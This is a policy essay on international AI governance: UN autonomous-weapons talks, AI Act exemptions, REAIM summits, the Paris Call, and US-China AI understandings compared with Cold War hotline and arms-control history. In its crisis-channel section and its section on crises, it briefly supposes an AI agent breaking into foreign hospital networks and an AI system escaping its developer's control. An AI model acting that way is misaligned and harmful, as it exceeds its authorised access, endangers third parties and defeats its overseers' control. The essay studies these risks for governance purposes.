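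| 3.30 a.m. on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so this account may be harder on Russia and the United States than a neutral one. But news agencies describe the same result. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and that Israel also opposed binding rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

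The new mandate is a small advance on the old one. In 2023 member states asked the experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 2025). They have now asked for the instrument itself, but still have not decided its nature. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might see the glass as half empty.

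The United States and Russia took the same side on autonomous weapons despite their rivalry. Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Each may want the weapons because it expects the other, or China, to have them. But a state with a large arms industry might want to avoid limits even without a serious rival. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify.

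### Exemptions for armies and spies

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. National governments then pressed for a wider exemption. The final Act, passed in 2024, does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a private contractor. A company must meet the Act's requirements to sell a face recognition system to the police, but not to sell a version to an intelligence service for national security work.

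The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in 2024. It was the first binding international treaty on AI, and the United States signed it under President Biden. The convention does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

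The EU's founding treaties leave national security to its member countries, and trade agreements have had security exceptions since the 1940s, so competition with China or the United States is not the main reason for these exemptions. But rivalry can widen an exemption without any change to its wording, by leading governments to treat more kinds of AI as a matter of national security.

Companies can similarly limit what others see. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, points out that the AI Act lets officials demand confidential information only when "strictly necessary", a phrase it doesn't define, and that companies can invoke trade secrets with little evidence. European policymakers had worried that stricter disclosure rules would put their companies at a disadvantage against faster-moving American and Chinese competitors.

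### Summits without the strongest states

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit ended with a non-binding declaration that countries could endorse.

| Summit | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
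| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

The 2026 REAIM document was the first that neither superpower signed, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Of the 85 countries that attended, fewer than half signed at the summit. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to be more restricted than their adversaries.

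Rivalry with China was not the only cause. Several people at the summit blamed tensions between the United States and Europe for some countries' reluctance to sign, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS mentions the dispute over Greenland, the war in Ukraine and disagreements about regulating large technology companies. It also thinks the summit lost momentum because it was delayed.

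The 2026 declaration was weak in content as well as short of signatures. A commission set up by the summits had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The declaration left this out, along with proposals for a permanent dialogue and a network of experts. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists Britain, France and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, among the signatories. They might not have signed if it had included the nuclear recommendation. In 2025 every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

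The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026, covers civilian AI. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) gave the first list of signatories, with six countries and ten companies. A day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) listed nine companies and nine countries, including the newly added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

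But American companies did sign, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. If they keep that promise, the Paris Call will affect some of the world's most advanced AI without the American government's consent.

The other promises are looser. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate", and everyone will explore whether a mechanism for sharing warnings would help. The text sets no common limit on risk. It commits developers to safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so the US government largely determines how demanding those standards are for American companies.

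### Rules loosened in the name of the race

Fear of losing a race can also weaken a country's own laws. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. Abiri attributes three assumptions to its supporters and rejects them all:

- Moving faster produces a lasting lead. Abiri answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.
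- Rules slow innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment.
- A lead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri expects it to make cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons easier, and later to increase the danger of AI that nobody can control.

If every country loosens its rules, none gains much advantage over the others, and all are more exposed to accidents and misuse. Countries face the same prisoner's dilemma over domestic laws as they do over training runs.

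The second answer is the weakest. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI. The first answer won't persuade anyone who expects AI to start improving itself quickly, since even a short lead could then be decisive.

The clearest examples of this argument come from American politics. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China, but Congress did not enact it.

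The European Union is a harder test because it has the most ambitious AI law but has also weakened it. In 2026 it postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the deadline moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for some of these systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others.

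The Commission's main stated reason for the postponement was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and several countries had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules. Competition was also part of the case for change. The Commission presented the postponement as part of a wider effort to simplify European law, after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness had warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. Dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause.

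Leicht's account of the AI Act's history is consistent with both explanations. The Act began as a technical product-safety law and attracted little attention. Once AI became politically important, heads of government took over from specialists, treated the law as economic and security policy, and reopened compromises that officials had already settled, and the law almost failed as a result.

The postponement therefore only partly supports Abiri. The EU delayed its rules but did not repeal them, and the same amendment added a ban on apps that create fake nude images. It also kept the separate requirements for developers of general-purpose models, which bear more directly on the contest between the United States and China than rules for hiring software do. A second postponement after the standards are ready would be stronger evidence, because the EU would no longer have a practical excuse.

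### What can states do without Washington and Beijing?

Tran is optimistic about what middle powers can achieve. Tran's theory is about "technological swing states", such as South Korea, Singapore and India, which have advanced technology of their own and enough freedom to deal with both great powers.

The argument starts from the fact that even a developer with full access to a model often can't explain why it gave a particular answer, so governments rely increasingly on tests, audits and certificates. Drug regulators similarly approve medicines whose effects scientists can't fully explain, because they trust the trials and the monitoring afterwards. If the United States and China can't check each other's AI and don't trust each other's checks, a country that both trust could do the checking.

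Tran identifies three strategies for such a country. It can delay choosing between American and Chinese technology, side with one power on only some issues, or translate between the two powers' rules. For example, a Singaporean institute could test American and Chinese medical AI by the same method and issue certificates that hospitals in the United States and China accept.

Swing states could broker agreements on commercial products, but a limit on frontier AI would be much harder to broker. An inspector from Singapore would see the same secrets in an American data centre as one from China. The United States might trust the Singaporean inspector more, but it would still worry about Chinese spies in the inspector's office. Swing states also depend on the powers they would mediate between. Singapore's ties to both powers would make it a useful broker, but they can also bring it under suspicion.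 The American chip rule of November 2026 already treats it as a smuggling risk.

Leicht doubts that middle powers have much influence. He argues that their governments care less and know less about AI than the two great powers they want to constrain, and that the great powers may see any proposal from them as an attempt to catch up. His evidence is how quietly middle powers accepted the AI Diffusion Rule, which set three tiers of access to advanced chips. India should have contested its place in the second tier, and the EU should have objected to having its members split between tiers, but neither made much effort.

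Governments seem to take AI more seriously now, as the Paris Call and Britain's plans suggest, but interest alone gives them no leverage. Leicht thinks they could still be useful in a crisis. Countries that have hosted difficult negotiations, such as Switzerland and Qatar, could provide neutral ground if they understood the issues beforehand. He also recommends preparing short proposals that leaders could adopt separately at an emergency summit, since nobody will have time to design a new institution.

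On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Two days earlier, the autonomous weapons talks had missed his previous deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the new deadline. A framework limited to reporting on risks could be ready in time, but one that puts inspectors in American and Chinese data centres probably could not.

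A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain plans to seek agreement on it during its G20 presidency in 2027. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, so the compact could include the states that matter most. But the G20 also works by consensus, so any of the three could do to the compact what Russia did in Geneva. Britain would then have to either weaken the text to keep every member or seek a stronger agreement without those that objected.

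A coalition without the great powers can still enforce some things:

- Members can set conditions for selling AI in their markets. Under the AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models that breaks the rules can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, wherever it is based.
- They can control what their own armed forces and public services buy and use.
- They can share test results and warnings with each other.
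- A few could restrict exports. The Netherlands and Japan, which both signed the Paris Call, are home to important makers of chipmaking equipment.

The Netherlands and Japan have less power through their equipment makers than they appear to. These companies use American technology, and both countries depend on the United States for their defence. The two countries can join an American effort to restrict China, but they would find it very hard to withhold equipment from factories that supply American AI companies.

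Coalitions of middle powers have the most influence over products that companies want to sell to them, and the least over secret research and military AI, where a race would do the most harm. If an American developer trains a dangerous model in Texas and uses it only inside the company to speed up its own research, a European regulator has no customer to protect or product to ban, and it can't enter the data centre. The same is true of a model that a Chinese company builds for the Chinese army.

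### Do weak agreements still set norms?

Supporters of weak agreements reply that rules can change behaviour even when nobody enforces them. Governments get used to a standard, officials build it into their procedures, and breaking it becomes embarrassing. The Soviet programme offers some support for this. Soviet leaders had to hide their germ weapons and so could not openly threaten anyone with them, and Yeltsin's admission treated the programme as a wrong to put right. No government today openly claims to have biological weapons, but the norm did not stop the Soviet Union from making them.

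Landmines are a closer comparison for autonomous weapons. In the 1990s the CCW's consensus rule had produced only weak limits on mines, so a group of states negotiated a full ban outside it, without the United States, Russia or China. Most of the world joined after 1997. Members destroyed tens of millions of mines, and the legal trade in them nearly ended. The United States never joined, but it hardly used such mines after 1991. Some observers of the Geneva talks want states to negotiate on autonomous weapons outside the CCW too.

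After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the ban, saying that they might need mines to defend themselves. The norm had lasted for a quarter of a century before the states that felt most threatened abandoned it. If autonomous weapons prove as useful as they seem to be in Ukraine, a ban on them without the main military powers would probably start losing members sooner.

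Researchers also disagree about what high compliance proves. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states mostly keep agreements because the agreements require little beyond what they would have done anyway. By that reasoning, 45 states could sign a military AI declaration and comply with it fully without changing their behavior.

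The evidence from AI so far is mainly about what countries have said. The Netherlands and South Korea turned ideas from the REAIM summits into UN resolutions in 2024 and 2025, which RSIS sees as a way to bring those ideas to more countries. The resolutions don't show that any army has changed how it uses AI.

The Paris Call should allow a better test, because some leading American developers signed it and others did not. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. If OpenAI and Anthropic start doing so and Google and Meta don't, the Paris Call may have made a difference. But the signatories may already have been planning to publish, so researchers would also need to compare what each company disclosed before November 2026 with what it discloses afterwards.

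## What have the United States and China agreed on, and could they agree on more?

The United States and China both stayed out of the Paris Call, but since 2024 they have reached several understandings with each other about AI. These cover how the two governments talk and which decisions they leave to people, but they don't limit what either country may build.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the United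 States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The two sides announced no second round.

In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration had put a similar rule into a national security memorandum a month earlier. China had resisted declaring this in public, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Both governments included the commitment in their summaries of the meeting, in almost the same words. But the commitment is not part of a treaty, and neither government explained what counts as human control.

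At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI, as Zhu (2026) reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. Officials held the talks that September, with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described them as the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. China's commerce ministry presented them as part of a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

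Xi visited the White House a few days later. The two presidents reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*), but each government published a statement. The American statement announced a channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese statement was a single page. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that it covered the same channel and the November dialogue, and that China's foreign ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces.

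The White House added that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses that term for all AI, so it is unclear from the name whether the dialogue is about ordinary chatbots, weapons or systems far more capable than people. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. By mid-November, neither government had explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

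Bessent gave the fullest advance account of the dialogue planned for November. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping decisions under human judgement, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later public accounts describe a conversation between the presidents in Shenzhen on 19 November, but don't make clear whether technical officials held separate talks.

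After that conversation Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a more specific understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying in one interview both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Only the first wording would clearly cover a drone choosing its target. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

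| Step | In published statements | Known from officials' remarks | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing of substance | What counts as control |
| Washington, September 2026 | A continuing dialogue and an incident channel | The United States wanted alerts about threats to national security | What counts as an incident, who answers, what happens next |
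| Dialogue due by November 2026 | The deadline | Model testing and human judgement were on the agenda | Who takes part, what they must produce |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No explanation of how it would work | Humans take part in major military decisions; "minimum guardrails" | "Major", "involved" and "minimum" |

None of these steps comes with inspections or penalties.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Lenta.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином* (2026). They will probably focus on tariffs and the trade truce, which expires in January. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had already cut back the summit's agenda. Any new step on AI in Miami is therefore more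 likely to come from the two presidents than from the G20.

### Why these steps succeeded

The agreements require almost nothing of either country's AI developers. Neither government had announced that it wanted to let a computer launch nuclear weapons, so neither gave up much by promising not to. The incident channel carries only the information that the sender chooses to share. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview insisted that American companies must keep their technological lead.

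Both sides also benefit, because a government that quickly learns an apparent attack was an accident can avoid retaliating. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks also give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). China presumably hopes to learn similar things about the United States, which may limit how frank the talks are.

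The choice of negotiators has helped too. The two countries' trade teams, which meet often and know each other, now largely handle AI, according to Fudan University. *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), an essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), adds that both Trump-Xi summits that year included more trade officials and company executives than Biden's meetings with Xi. In September Xi flew straight to Washington even though the UN General Assembly was meeting in New York. Beijing supports the UN, but it evidently also values direct talks with the Americans.

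But trade officials may know little about AI safety, and a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt talks about AI accidents. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* argues that the leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can test models, set thresholds and act on what they learn.

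The promises about human control are also weak because nobody can check whether they are kept. A missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a program ordered its launch, and inspectors who examined the launch system would see some of a country's most closely guarded secrets. The word "involved" also sets a low standard, because it covers an officer who must approve 100 targets in an hour and has 36 seconds for each.

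So the promises depend on each government continuing to want people in charge. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated launch decisions might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system designed to retaliate even after an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts the dead hand still relied on a few duty officers in a bunker, so it might satisfy a rule that humans be "involved". China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States. If Chinese leaders came to fear that American AI could find their missiles and submarines, the promise made in Lima would become harder for them to keep just when Americans most wanted them to keep it.

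### A line between capitals and rules for warships

The United States and the Soviet Union made two agreements during the Cold War that resemble the current steps. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a message from Khrushchev. The next June, the two countries agreed to set up a direct line, known as the "hotline". It linked teleprinters rather than telephones so that leaders would have time to think and translators would make fewer mistakes.

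The American and Soviet governments needed secure encryption for their hotline, but neither wanted to show the other its secret methods. They used a commercial Norwegian machine, and each country supplied the keys for its own messages, so each revealed almost nothing to the other. The hotline was useful in the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when President Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were heading towards a damaged American ship, in waters where Soviet ships were also operating.

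An AI channel faces a problem that the hotline mostly did not, because a government may not know what its own companies' systems are doing. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into Chinese hospital networks, and Beijing at first thinks a deliberate attack is as likely as an accident. Beijing expects Washington to send a warning in 90 per cent of accidents and, as a cover story, in 20 per cent of deliberate attacks. A warning then lowers Beijing's estimate that the attack was deliberate from 50 to 18 per cent. Silence raises it to 89 per cent, even if Washington is silent only because it does not know about the accident.

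The channel could therefore make matters worse if a company lost control of an agent and did not tell Washington. It will work well only if developers have to report such incidents to their governments quickly. It also depends on honesty, because Beijing would learn nothing from a warning if it believed that Washington would send one as often to disguise an attack as to report a real loss of control.

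A crisis channel also helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have long been wary of crisis arrangements, which they think may encourage American forces to take more risks near China. A civilian channel for AI incidents may avoid some of that suspicion, but probably not if the incident involves a weapon.

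The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was more detailed than the hotline. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other, and some had collided. The two navies agreed to keep a safe distance when watching each other's ships, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at them, and to announce dangerous exercises in advance. The agreement did not limit how many ships either country could build or where on the high seas it could send them.

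Naval officers from the two countries also met every year to review what had gone wrong. Serious incidents became less frequent but did not stop. The rules were meant to prevent accidents and could do little about deliberate collisions, such as in 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail there.

The comparison suggests how the United States and China could improve their existing arrangements without limiting AI itself. They could list the events that call for an alert, such as the theft of a model able to design biological weapons or an AI agent spreading across foreign networks. They could test the channel every month and hold an annual review among people who understand the systems. American and Soviet captains could see a ship coming too close and usually knew whose it was, but the United States and China might not be able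 to tell who owned an AI agent that carried out an attack, so they would also need an agreed way to exchange technical evidence.

### Safety research that rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked which kinds of safety research the United States and China could do together with little risk. They considered whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a rival a chance to commit sabotage, for example by hiding a flaw in software that both countries would use.

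They found verification research and shared protocols the most suitable areas. Researchers can study verification using small models and ordinary chips. The results are most useful if both governments trust them, which is easier when both took part in the research. Shared protocols, such as procedures for reporting incidents or running safety tests, can set out what a developer should do without revealing how its models work.

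The paper also considered model evaluations and infrastructure for AI systems, where cooperation can carry more risk. To build a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, researchers have to know which steps are hard, and that knowledge could help someone make one. Results can also show a rival where a country's best models are weak. The risk of the exchange on model testing that Bessent described would depend on what officials shared. They could safely compare how long before release developers should test a model and who should do the testing. They would have more reason to withhold the test questions and the scores.

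Cold War governments sometimes drew a similar distinction. American officials let the Soviet Union know about the electronic locks that keep a nuclear weapon from being used without permission, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. They could explain the locks' purpose and general workings without revealing how to defeat an American one.

Safety research can still help the side that is behind. For instance, a method that makes models more reliable also makes them more useful, including to an army. This is a good reason to begin with verification. Research on verification could also make it possible to check limits that the two governments would refuse today, which incident reports would not do.

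### Would a frightening crisis change their minds?

American, British and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, and inspection was one of the main obstacles. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union was offering three.

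The Cuban missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to show that they could reach an agreement. Less than ten months later, in August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without sending inspectors to the other's territory, but it did not ban underground tests.

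The crisis helped produce the treaty, but so did fear of radioactive fallout, which people in many countries had felt since the 1950s. Negotiators reached agreement by dropping the part that needed intrusive inspection, not because the crisis had persuaded either side to accept what it had refused before. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. China, then close to its first test, refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

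Other shocks drove the great powers further apart. The Korean War led to a huge American military build-up, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ended any chance that the US Senate would approve the second agreement on long-range missiles. People who predict that an AI disaster will bring the great powers together are drawing on the Cuban missile crisis and overlooking these cases.

How the two governments responded to an AI incident would depend largely on what they thought had happened. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and damaged both countries, each might conclude that its own systems could do the same. If they blamed each other, or thought the incident showed how powerful AI had become, they might race harder. Early reports would probably be confusing, and the first version to reach the public could be hard to correct.

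A crisis may also pass before anyone has a proposal ready. Negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had five years of drafts and arguments to draw on, so a quick political decision was enough. A quick agreement on AI would most likely be partial too, covering only what each side can already observe. It might limit very large data centres but not improvements in algorithms.

### New leaders

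Ronald Reagan opposed the arms agreements of the 1970s and in 1983 called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", but by the end of 1987 he had signed the INF Treaty with it. The usual explanation is that Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons, and accepted inspectors whom earlier Soviet leaders had kept out.

Reagan had begun to change before Gorbachev took power. In a January 1984 speech, he called for dialogue and spoke of the two peoples' common interests. But three Soviet leaders died in less than two and a half years, so he had no Soviet partner who could respond for long. The case therefore supports the narrower claim that an agreement became possible once both leaders wanted it at the same time. This would have been very hard to forecast, because few people in 1984 expected the next Soviet leader to dismantle so much of the confrontation.

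China seems unlikely to have a new leader soon. Xi has led it since 2012, has removed the limit on presidential terms, and has no obvious successor. Trump's term ends in January 2029, but the prospect of a new president is a poor basis for predicting which way policy will move, because that president might favour stricter limits on AI or reject the understandings Trump has made.

Leaders can also change course while in office. At the White House in September 2026, Xi called for keeping AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Two months later Trump spoke favourably of minimum guardrails, but on the same trip he also promised to block strong regulation. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, had meanwhile warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

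Agreements that depend on good relations between two leaders may not outlast those relations. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. The idea of keeping people in control of weapons has already survived one change of American president, perhaps because it required little of either president. Biden agreed to it for nuclear decisions, and Trump's officials have described a broader version.

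### Better monitoring

Improvements in monitoring helped make SALT I and the INF Treaty possible. Governments have more control over this cause of agreement than over crises or a rival's choice of leader, because they can fund better monitoring devices. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements, though rivals might distrust an AI inspector as much as any other monitoring device.

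The history of nuclear testing shows the limits of this approach. In 1996 states adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also forbids underground tests, and they have since built a worldwide network of seismic and other stations that has detected every test North Korea has announced. But the treaty has still not entered into force. The United States and China signed it but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

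Monitoring solved much of the verification problem that had divided Kennedy and Khrushchev, but the great powers found other reasons to hold back from a full ban on nuclear tests. Some American senators doubted that the country could maintain its weapons indefinitely without testing them. Even with excellent verification, a cap on AI training could face a similar objection from a government that wanted to keep the option of training a larger model.

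### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

One objection to forecasting an AI race is that the forecasts make a race more likely. This can happen if the rivalry is an assurance game. With the payoffs used earlier, a government would hold back only if it was more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would. If a warning about a Chinese crash programme lowered American officials' confidence from 60 to 40 per cent, they would decide to race. Chinese officials would see this and lose confidence too, and the warning would come true even if it had originally been false. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the warning would not change either government's choice.

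Something similar happened with missiles. In the late 1950s many American politicians and analysts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961 satellite photographs had persuaded American intelligence that the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen launchers. The United States still built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the 1960s, and the Soviet Union built up its own force to match.

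Talk of an AI race is common in the United States. Rendall and colleagues cite a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Chinese policy gives some support to their view that China is not yet racing to superintelligence. The "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet issued in August 2025 concentrates on getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, and aims for more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. China's government also held up its own companies' imports of H200 chips, which it probably would not have done if it believed that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

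The evidence is mixed. DeepSeek's founder has said the company's goal is artificial general intelligence, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive set out a path to superintelligence. Chinese developers also have less compute than American ones, which may partly explain their government's restraint. If China made or bought enough chips to compete on equal terms, its priorities might change. A secret programme is possible too, though a very large one would be hard to hide.

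Toning down talk of a race would not stop American companies from competing for customers and investors, and Chinese officials will judge the United States by what those companies build as well as by what presidents promise. Americans trying to judge China would learn the most from a decision in Beijing to pool several companies' chips in one project. Such a decision would be much stronger evidence of a race for superintelligence than another speech in Washington about that race.
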